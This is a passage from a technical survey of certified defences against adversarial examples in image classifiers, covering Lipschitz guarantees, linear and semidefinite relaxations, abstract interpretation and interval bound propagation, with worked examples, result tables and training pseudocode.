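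Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue for training on an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than the lower bound that an attack gives. Training favours weights with a low estimated loss. When the estimate comes from an attack, these include weights that merely make the attack work badly, as happened with FGSM training. A poor upper bound overestimates the loss, so training tends to avoid the weights that produce it.

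### A guarantee from the steepest gradient

A margin can't fall faster than its steepest gradient allows. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this fact into a guarantee for individual images. Let m_j be the margin against rival class j, and let R be any radius. For changes measured by Euclidean length, the prediction stays the same as long as the change is shorter than

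$$\min\left\{R,\; \min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2 \le R} \|\nabla m_j(y)\|_2}\right\}.$$

The guarantee stops at R because it does not account for gradients further away. A larger R raises this limit but may include steeper gradients, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the best result.

In the toy network, the gradient is largest where both ReLUs are active, with length 2. At the point (−2, 0) the margin is 3.5, so a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network guarantees safety up to a distance of 3.5/2 = 1.75. But the region with the largest gradient is 2 away. Within that distance no gradient is longer than √2, and 3.5/√2 ≈ 2.47 is more than 2, so a local Lipschitz constant guarantees safety up to a distance of 2.

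Calculating the steepest gradient in a region is difficult for deep networks, because the bound has to treat almost every path through the layers separately. Hein and Andriushchenko calculated it only for kernel methods, such as support vector machines, and for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and a smooth approximation of the ReLU. For these networks, the local guarantees were up to eight times as large as those from a global Lipschitz constant, which Szegedy and colleagues had suggested using.

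Their training penalised differences between the gradients of the logits instead of using the guarantee itself. It applied the penalty only at the training images, though a gradient can be small at an image and large nearby. On MNIST, the penalty improved the guarantees with little or no loss of accuracy. In one example, fooling the network on a handwritten "1" took a change of length 2.6, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 for networks with standard forms of regularisation. The altered digit looked halfway between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees didn't improve significantly. The penalty also made a 32-layer network two to three times harder to attack, but there was no guarantee for a network that deep.

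### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained directly on a provable bound, and their method works for several layers. It starts by relaxing each ReLU separately. Take an undecided ReLU with input z, output h and limits l < 0 < u on its input. Wong and Kolter replace the exact rule h = max(z, 0) with three inequalities:

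$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph of h against z, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The inequalities describe the triangle with these three corners, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A ReLU that can't change state within the ball needs no relaxation. Letting the variable a in Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same triangle.

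In the toy network, both ReLUs have limits of −2 and 2 on the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), so the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Adding the inequalities for the two neurons gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves that the network is robust on this ball. The true minimum is 1.5, and the crude relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.5. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound than the crude one because it bounds each output in terms of its input. At (1, 1), the only point where h1 can reach 2, it limits h2 to at most 1.

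The triangles, the affine layers and the limits on the pixels are all linear constraints, so finding the lowest margin they allow for a whole network is a linear program. If that margin is positive for every rival class, the image is safe. But solving a program for every training image and every rival class would take far too long, because each program has variables for every neuron.

### Any dual solution is a proof

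Wong and Kolter use the linear program's dual so that they don't have to solve the program itself. Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the best bound provable by multiplying the program's conditions by suitable numbers and adding them up. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one.

The toy calculation above is a dual solution. It adds the two ReLU inequalities, each multiplied by 1, to the condition x1 ≤ 1. One could instead bound each neuron separately, using x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 for h1, and x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 for h2. This proves only that h1 + h2 ≤ 4, which is too weak to be useful here. No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3, because the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

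Good multipliers come from a single backward pass through the network:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace the output of each undecided ReLU with a straight line. If its weight in the sum is negative, use the upper edge of the triangle. If its weight is positive, use a line αz, with α between 0 and 1, which never lies above the ReLU.
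3. Substitute the affine layer for z, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat until only pixel values remain.
4. Take the value of this last sum at the original image and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

In the toy network, step 2 turns 3.5 − h1 − h2 into 1.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2), and step 3 simplifies this to 1.5 − x1. At (0, 0) its value is 1.5, and the only nonzero pixel weight is −1, so step 4 gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the best bound the linear program can give.

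The pass is almost the same as backpropagation. The weights go backwards through the same matrices, and each ReLU leaves them unchanged if it is active, sets them to zero if it is inactive, and multiplies them by u/(u − l) if it is undecided. Wong and Kolter also set α, the slope that α,β-CROWN tunes, to u/(u − l), so that positive and negative weights are scaled by the same factor.

The same procedure gives the limits l and u when applied to each neuron instead of the margin. It starts with the first layer, where the limits are exact, and uses each layer's limits to calculate the next layer's. This part takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every pixel value and another for every undecided ReLU.

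### Training on the bound

The cross-entropy loss falls as the margins grow, so putting the lower bounds on the margins into its formula gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. In the toy network, this bound is 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the true worst case and 0.97 for the crude relaxation. With more than two classes, the bound is somewhat looser, because the worst image for one rival class may not be the worst for another. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, including the limits on the neurons. In some runs on MNIST, training got stuck when it used the full ε from the start, but raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first half of training solved this.

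Wong and Kolter trained a network with two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the dual bound | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The true error that Tjeng and colleagues later calculated for a network of this design and training, 4.38%, lies between the last two figures.

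The bound is this tight only because of the training. After training, few of the network's ReLUs were undecided for a typical image, and about 90% of those in the third layer were always inactive. Many convolutional filters had mostly zero weights, and some had only zeros. Training encourages this because step 4 subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so large weights increase the loss.

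A network can also become easy to certify by becoming bad at its task. Wong and Kolter trained small networks to recognise human activities from smartphone data, at several radii. At ε = 0.25, the FGSM error was 64.24% and the verified error 64.47%, so the network's robustness was known almost exactly, but the clean error was 47.66%. At ε = 1, all three errors were 81.80%, as one would expect of a network that gives the same answer to every input. Among image datasets, the training also increased clean error more outside MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format, the clean error rose from 9.36% to 21.73% at ε = 0.1, and the verified error was 34.53%.

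Wong and Kolter also propose using the certificate to detect adversarial examples among new, unlabelled images. The system flags an image if it can't prove that the prediction stays the same for every image within ε of it. This catches every adversarial image made by changing a correctly classified image by at most ε, but it also flags some images that aren't adversarial.

### A bound from eigenvalues

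Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different relaxation at about the same time. Like Hein and Andriushchenko, they start from the steepest gradient in the ball, but measure changes to the input with the ℓ∞ norm, so the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, as in FGSM.

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends only on which ReLUs are active. Let s_i be 1 if ReLU i is active and 0 if it isn't, let W hold the weights of the first layer, and let v hold the weights of the hidden neurons in the margin. The margin can fall by at most ε times

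$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \text{diag}(v)\, s,$$

where m is the number of hidden neurons and d the number of pixel values. The variables t select the sign of each gradient entry. The maximum covers every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, even those that no image produces. In the toy network it is 2, so the margin is at least 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is exactly right.

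With hundreds of neurons and pixels, this maximisation resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but it has a well-known relaxation. After s is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the relaxation replaces each variable with a vector of length at most 1 and each product of two variables with the dot product of their vectors. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. In the toy network, the maximum rises from 2 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, with the vectors for the two ReLUs at 45 degrees on either side of a fixed direction. The margin is therefore at least 1.09, a tighter bound than the 0.5 from the triangles.

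The semidefinite bound can also be looser than the triangle method's. The amount it subtracts from an image's margin depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image, however far that image is from a steep region. In the ball of radius 1 around (−2, 0), neither of the toy network's ReLUs can become active, so the triangle method gives the exact margin of 3.5, while the semidefinite bound is again 1.09.

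Solving the program took about ten minutes for each of the 45 pairs of digits, or around eight hours for a network, which is far too slow for training. Raghunathan and colleagues again used the dual. If M is a matrix built from the weights, P is the matrix of all the dot products and D is its number of rows, then any list of D numbers c gives a valid bound:

$$\max_P \langle M, P\rangle \;\le\; D \cdot \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \text{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0).$$

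Here ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. The margin falls by at most ε/4 times this bound. Training adjusts c along with the network's weights, so a certificate is available at every step without a separate solver. Each step needs the top eigenvector of each of nine matrices, one matrix for each pairing of a randomly chosen class with another class.

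On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network with 500 hidden neurons had a clean error of 4.2%, and the certificate showed that no attack could raise the error above 35%. PGD raised it to about 16%. An adversarially trained network of the same design had an error of 11% under PGD, but the upper bound from its semidefinite certificate was far higher.

### Certificates that suit only their own networks

To compare the two methods fairly, Wong and Kolter trained a network of this smaller design on their linear bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues then tested both networks at ε = 0.1:

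| Bound used in training | Error under PGD | Verified error, semidefinite bound | Verified error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound proves almost nothing about the other network, although PGD attacks succeed on at most 22% of the images for either network. Certified training therefore makes a network more robust and also steers its weights towards values for which one particular relaxation is tight.

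A verifier that worked on any network would avoid this dependence. In a second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended their approach to ReLU networks of any depth. The new relaxation is tighter than earlier ones and gave meaningful guarantees for three networks whose training hadn't used it. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) proved that this relaxation is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually loose for several layers.

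### Larger networks through random projections

Wong and Kolter's small MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. In the worst case, the computation their method needs grows with the square of the network's size. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to a constant multiple of the computation needed for ordinary training.

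The slow step is finding the sum of absolute weights that links each neuron to the pixels, because the exact calculation needs every weight. Wong and colleagues estimate the sum with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution. Multiplying each weight a_i by an independent Cauchy number and adding the results gives a total that also has a Cauchy distribution, stretched by a factor of Σ|a_i|. The median absolute value of such totals is Σ|a_i|, so a few dozen random vectors sent through the network can replace a separate pass for each of 784 or 3,072 pixel values. A similar method handles the undecided ReLUs.

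The estimate can be too low, so it isn't a strict upper bound during training. The final certificates still hold, because Wong and colleagues calculate the exact bound when they test the network. On the small MNIST network, the verified error was only slightly higher with 50 random vectors (4.99%) than with exact training (4.48%). Wong and colleagues also extended the dual method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

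| Dataset and ε | Network | ReLUs | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large convolutional | 28,064 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small convolutional | 4,804 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The best earlier verified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%, so 46.11% was a large improvement. The result at 8/255 is much weaker. The network classifies only 28.67% of unaltered images correctly, whereas the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% correctly even under their strongest attack. More neurons didn't reliably help. At the same radius, a convolutional network with 62,464 ReLUs had a higher verified error than one with 6,244. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on large weights, which grows with ε and reduces many filters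 to zero, so much of a large network goes unused.

Their remedy was a cascade, a series of networks in which each one trains only on the images that the earlier networks couldn't certify. Cascades lowered the verified error to 36.41% at 2/255 and 70.95% at 8/255, though the clean error at 2/255 rose to 35.93%. These figures deserve less trust than those for single networks. The first network may certify an original image but not an altered version of it, even though it gives both the same label. The cascade would then pass the altered image to the next network, which may label it differently, and the first network's certificate doesn't rule this out.

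### Boxes and zonotopes

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, took their bounds from program analysis. Abstract interpretation checks a program by running it on a description of a set of inputs instead of a single input. Each operation produces a new description that covers every result. For a classifier, the first description is the ball, and the image is safe if the final description contains only positive margins. Their system, DiffAI, makes these operations differentiable and trains the network using the resulting bounds.

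The type of description is called a domain. The simplest is the box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and is the crude relaxation used in the toy example. A zonotope also records how neurons depend on shared variables. If the toy network's inputs are e1 and e2, each between −1 and 1, the inputs to its two ReLUs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Their sum is 2·e1, which the zonotope limits to at most 2, while the box allows a sum as high as 4.

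A zonotope can't describe a triangle, so it encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, such as 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. It represents the gap between them with a new variable, which gives h = 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 for the first neuron and the same formula with e4 for the second. The sum h1 + h2 is then e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least 0.5. Wong and Kolter's fixed α gives the same pair of lines.

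Extra variables make zonotopes slower than boxes, and Mirman and colleagues offer several operations that trade precision against speed. They also use a hybrid zonotope, which combines shared variables with a separate error range for each neuron. Without shared variables, it is an ordinary box. A follow-up paper, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019), reports provable training for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, much larger networks than earlier systems could handle. It also introduces abstract layers, which change the precision of the description during training but don't affect the network's ordinary output.

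### Size, cost and accuracy

| Method | Largest network with certificates | Best verified error on MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Main cost of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and Andriushchenko | One hidden layer, 1,024 neurons | Euclidean changes only | Grows rapidly with depth |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, first method | One hidden layer, 500 neurons | 35% | Top eigenvectors of nine matrices per step |
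| Wong and Kolter | Three hidden layers, 4,804 ReLUs | 5.82% | One pass per pixel value and per undecided ReLU |
| Wong and colleagues | Residual network, 107,496 ReLUs | 3.67% (single network) | 50 random vectors, plus exact bounds for testing |

Most of the drop from 35% to 5.82% probably comes from the change in network rather than the change in relaxation. On the same small architecture, the linear bound gave 26%, and Wong and Kolter report that its clean error was higher than the semidefinite method's. The linear bound's main advantage was that it worked for convolutional networks with several layers.

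Even with random projections, one pass through the training data took 11 minutes for the large MNIST network and 28 minutes for the residual network on CIFAR-10. Neither group scaled its method to full-size ImageNet. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) argue that training on such upper bounds is often difficult to optimise and still hard to scale. They used simple intervals instead, which Wong and Kolter had dismissed as essentially vacuous for networks with several layers.

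## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, using the same boxes as DiffAI and the crude relaxation in the toy example. Wong and Kolter had dismissed these simple intervals, which went on to produce most of the best verified errors of 2018. Gowal and colleagues kept the interval arithmetic but changed the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule. These changes were enough to beat methods with much tighter relaxations on most of the benchmarks they tried. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

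### A rule for each kind of layer

The calculation starts from the ball, which gives each pixel an interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. A rule for each layer then turns the layer's input intervals into output intervals.

For an affine layer Wz + b, it is convenient to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the distance between its limits. The new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

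where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. For the radius, take a neuron with weights 2 and −3 whose inputs have radii of 0.1 and 0.2. The first input can shift the sum by 0.2 in either direction and the second by 0.6, so the new radius is 0.8. This is the argument that gave the exact bound for a linear classifier, applied to every neuron in the layer.

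A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits of the input interval gives the limits of the output interval. The interval [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2], [−3, −1] becomes [0, 0], and [1, 4] stays the same. The same method works for other functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid and tanh in some older networks.

The affine rule could use the limits directly, but when a weight is negative, the input's upper limit contributes to the output's lower limit. Positive and negative weights would therefore have to be handled separately, which takes four matrix multiplications instead of two. Gowal and colleagues instead convert between limits and centres at every layer, because the conversion takes little time compared with a multiplication. Calculating all the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, far less than calculating Wong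 and Kolter's exact bound.

### The two-neuron example

In the toy network, on the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), the rules give these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| margin = 3.5 − h1 − h2 | 1.5 | 2 | [−0.5, 3.5] |

The lower limit on the margin is negative, so the proof fails, although the network is robust.

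The intervals for h1 and h2 are both correct, but they don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same two inputs. As the inputs vary, the pair (h1, h2) fills a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two intervals describe the whole square around this triangle, including the corner (2, 2), which the pair cannot reach.

This kind of error can grow from layer to layer. Suppose the network had no ReLUs and its second layer calculated half the sum and half the difference of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The results would be x1 and x2 again, which lie between −1 and 1. But the interval rule gives each a radius of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, twice the true radius of 1.

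The looseness also reduces the radius that a verifier can certify. On a ball of radius ε around (0, 0), the interval lower bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 3.5 − 2ε. The network is robust for any radius below 1.75, but interval bounds can prove this only for radii below 0.875, and the triangle relaxation only for radii below about 1.17.

### Worst-case logits and the loss

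Applying the affine rule to the last layer gives an interval for each logit. In the worst case these intervals allow, the true class's logit is at its lower limit and every other logit is at its upper limit. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, with the true class first, and each can move by 0.5, the worst-case logits are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The true class still has the highest logit, so the image is safe. The cross-entropy loss is 0.41 for the worst-case logits and 0.17 for the original ones.

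Bounding the logits separately adds an easily avoided error to the margin's bound. Suppose the margin in the toy network came from two logits, 3.5 + h1 for the true class and 2·h1 + h2 for its rival. The first is at least 3.5 and the second at most 6, so the margin is at least −2.5. But this bound uses h1 = 0 in the first logit and h1 = 2 in the second. Subtracting the logits before applying the intervals gives 3.5 − h1 − h2, whose lower bound is −0.5, as before.

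Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin in this way for every rival class j. If logit j has weights w_j and constant b_j, and v_j = w_y − w_j is the difference from the true class's weights, the lower bound on the margin is

$$m_j = v_j \cdot \mu + (b_y - b_j) - |v_j| \cdot r.$$

As in Wong and Kolter's method, putting these bounds into the cross-entropy formula gives the worst-case loss. Training minimises a weighted average of this and the loss on the unaltered image:

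$$L = \kappa \cdot L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa) \cdot L_{\text{worst}}.$$

One training step, written out in full, is as follows:

```
given: a batch of images x with labels y, and the step number t

ε, κ  ← values from the schedule for step t
z     ← network(x)                          # logits of the unaltered images
low   ← x − ε
high  ← x + ε

for each hidden layer with weights W and constants b:
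    μ    ← (high + low) / 2
    r    ← (high − low) / 2
    μ    ← W μ + b
    r    ← |W| r
    low  ← ReLU(μ − r)
    high ← ReLU(μ + r)

μ ← (high + low) / 2
r ← (high − low) / 2
for each rival class j:
    v    ← w[y] − w[j]                      # last layer merged with the margin
    m[j] ← v·μ + b[y] − b[j] − |v|·r

clean ← cross_entropy(z, y)
worst ← log(1 + sum over j of exp(−m[j]))
loss  ← κ · clean + (1 − κ) · worst
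change all weights and constants to lower the loss
```

The last step uses ordinary backpropagation, which works because the bounds are computed using multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. IBP doesn't need to run an attack or solve a separate optimisation problem. On one graphics card, an epoch of training for the small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training, and 120 seconds with the older certified method of Wong and colleagues, even with random projections.

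### Starting from a radius of zero

This training fails if it uses the full radius from the start. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, no network trained that way classified more than 11.35% of the test images correctly. Exactly that share of the test images are ones, so the best of these networks probably classified every image as a one. An untrained network has very wide intervals, and the easiest way to lower the worst-case loss is to make the logits depend less on the image.

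Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training. On MNIST, they kept these values for 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, they raised ε steadily to its target and lowered κ to its final value, and they trained for the remaining 48,000 steps at the target ε. On CIFAR-10, they raised ε and lowered κ over 50,000 of the 100,000 steps. The network thus learns to classify images while the bounds are still narrow, and afterwards each small increase in ε requires only a small adjustment.

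A final κ of 1/2 worked well on all the datasets, and keeping some weight on the unaltered images improved clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also tried a final κ of 0 and kept the better result, so the published figures may be slightly optimistic.

The target ε used in training can be larger than the test radius. The best MNIST result at 0.1 came from a network trained at 0.2, and the best results at 0.2 and 0.3 came from training at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on SVHN, the training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that the larger radius helps robustness generalise to new images. This is plausibly because bounds are usually a little worse on test images than on training images, and a network that has learned to keep its margins positive over a larger ball can tolerate slightly worse bounds. However, the larger radius also increased clean error on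 MNIST, from 1.06% for the network trained at 0.2 to 1.66% for the one trained at 0.4.

Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of the other changes by training ten networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4 for each combination of size, loss and last-layer treatment. They compared cross-entropy with a softplus loss, used in earlier methods, that penalises the margin against each incorrect class separately. The table gives the median verified error, calculated from the interval bounds alone.

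| Loss and last layer | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, separate | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus, merged | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy, separate | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy improved every result. Merging the last layer helped the small network considerably when the loss was softplus, but with cross-entropy it changed the result by only 0.73 points for the small network and 0.06 points for the large one. Across ten runs of the small network with both changes, the middle half of the results ranged from 23.10% to 26.63%, so 0.73 points is well within the variation between runs. The size of the network mattered more than either change, and the rising ε mattered most, because nothing worked without it.

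### Verified errors

The three networks had about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues verified each trained network with the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues instead of the interval bounds. This made the comparison fairer, because a network trained with one relaxation can look much worse when verified with another. For each test, the table shows the network with the lowest verified error. The PGD attack used 200 steps from each of 10 starting points.

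| Dataset and ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 10.21% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
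| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 37.56% |

The improvement was greatest at large radii. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the large IBP network reached 85.12% certified accuracy, compared with 51.02% for the small network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. The comparison value of 19.32% at 0.3 came from a method that penalises undecided ReLUs.

Some of the earlier figures in the last column make the progress look larger than it was. Wong and colleagues calculated their verified errors with their own relaxation. When Gowal and colleagues retrained networks with Wong's method and used the exact solver, the verified error was 3.01% instead of 3.67% on MNIST at 0.1, and 26.92% instead of 43.10% at 0.3. IBP was still clearly better at both radii. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains a second network to choose the dual multipliers had already reached a verified error of 73.33%, at a radius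 of about 7.65/255, slightly smaller than 8/255.

DiffAI, by Mirman and colleagues, had also trained networks with boxes, among other domains, so comparing it with IBP roughly tests the training recipe. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, DiffAI's best verified errors were 19.4% for small networks and 18.0% for medium ones, measured on 500 test images. The corresponding IBP networks had errors of 10.25% and 9.74% on all 10,000. The exact solver used to verify the IBP networks may explain part of the difference, but interval bounds alone gave the large IBP network a verified error of 8.21%.

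On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error of the IBP networks fell from 72.93% for the small network to 72.33% for the medium one and 67.96% for the large one. The dual method of Wong and colleagues had gained little from extra neurons in the same setting, and Gowal and colleagues couldn't train the large network with it at all. Many of the first-layer filters in the IBP networks were nearly all zeros, as in the networks of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits how much a network can represent, so a network needs more neurons to compensate.

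Under PGD attack, the IBP networks were usually a little less accurate than adversarially trained networks of similar size. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the error was 65.23% for IBP and 75.95% for PGD training. But this PGD-trained network was probably weak for its kind, since Mądry and colleagues had reported an error of 54.2% for a different network under their strongest attack. Gowal and colleagues accept that their result holds only for the network sizes they tested. On clean images, IBP had a much higher error than PGD training, at 50.51% against 20.33%.

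One of these IBP networks, trained at ε = 0.1, misclassified the handwritten eight that PGD failed to find. Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around the image and found that the misclassified images occupied only a corner of the ball. PGD steps that were too large moved back and forth between the edges without reaching that corner, and the gradient pointed in a different direction over much of the ball.

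### The exception at 2/255

The older method of Wong and colleagues did better than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its best single network had a verified error of 46.11%, almost four points lower than the large IBP network's. The gap was wider between the two medium networks, with 46.59% for the older method and 54.78% for IBP. The true gap may be larger, because the older results used a relaxation and the IBP results used an exact solver.

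When Gowal and colleagues retrained a network with the older method, its verified error was 49.96%, almost the same as IBP's 49.98%. That result is less convincing than the published one because the retrained network's verified error was more than three points higher, despite a stronger verifier. IBP did have the lowest clean error, at 29.84%, compared with 31.72% for the best published network and 36.01% for the retrained one.

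Gowal and colleagues found that the older method generally worked better at small radii. On MNIST, it was competitive at a radius of 0.1 but got worse quickly as the radius grew. The toy network doesn't explain this pattern, because both errors in it grow in proportion to the radius ε. But in a trained network, ε affects the weights as well as the bounds, and the older method's penalty on large weights grows with ε.

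### How loose the bounds are after training

If interval bounds were as loose on the trained networks as on the toy example, the exact solver would prove far more images safe than the intervals do. Gowal and colleagues compared the two on the same networks:

| Dataset and ε | Verified error from intervals | Verified error from the exact solver | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
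| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

At 8/255, the intervals missed only 48 of the 10,000 images that could count as safe with the exact solver. Training has therefore produced weights for which the loose method is nearly exact, at least for deciding whether an image is safe. (The intervals themselves can still be wider than the true ranges, as long as the margin stays positive.)

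The agreement is much weaker at 2/255, where the solver proved 590 more images safe. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the difference was largest for the network trained at the smaller radius. This makes sense if training has to force the intervals to be narrow, because a smaller ε constrains the weights less. A better verifier is therefore most useful at small radii, where intervals alone would considerably understate the network's robustness.

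Gowal and colleagues also tracked the bounds during training, on an artificial problem with 13 points in a square and a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They sampled many inputs from the ball around one point and compared the resulting outputs with the interval box. The box was far larger than the region of real outputs at the start, but fit it more closely after 200 steps and more closely still after 800.

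IBP is still used to calculate bounds during certified training, while branch-and-bound verifiers use tighter bounds to check the finished network. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), IBP is the method of choice for training because it is easier to optimise, despite being relatively loose.

### ImageNet at 64×64

Interval bound propagation needs little computation, which let Gowal and colleagues try certified training on ImageNet, a much harder dataset. They reduced the photographs to 64×64 pixels and trained a residual network with 8 million weights and 1.8 million ReLUs, nearly eight times as many ReLUs as in their large CIFAR-10 network. The perturbation radius was 1/255.

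| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | no useful bound |
| PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | no useful bound |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The certified accuracy is 6.13%, far above the 0.1% from always guessing the same class. Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this kind for ImageNet. They calculated the certified accuracy from interval bounds alone because an exact solver would have been too slow, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 9.12%, the accuracy under PGD.

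The IBP-trained network is a poor classifier, though. It gets only 15.96% of unaltered images right, while the PGD-trained network gets 29.97% right even under attack. IBP training raised the error on unaltered images by 35 percentage points, compared with less than three for PGD training.

### Wide intervals at the start of training

Each step of IBP training takes little compute, but increasing ε slowly requires many steps. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, using 32 specialised processor cores. With 350 epochs and smaller batches, the verified error at 8/255 was 71.70%. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the long schedule to very wide intervals in untrained networks and too many inactive ReLUs, and reduced training to 160 epochs.

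The first problem comes from the random weights with which training begins. A neuron's interval is as wide as the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. At the start, a neuron's input is as likely to be negative as positive, so the preceding ReLU removes half of the width on average. For a neuron with n inputs, the average width therefore changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

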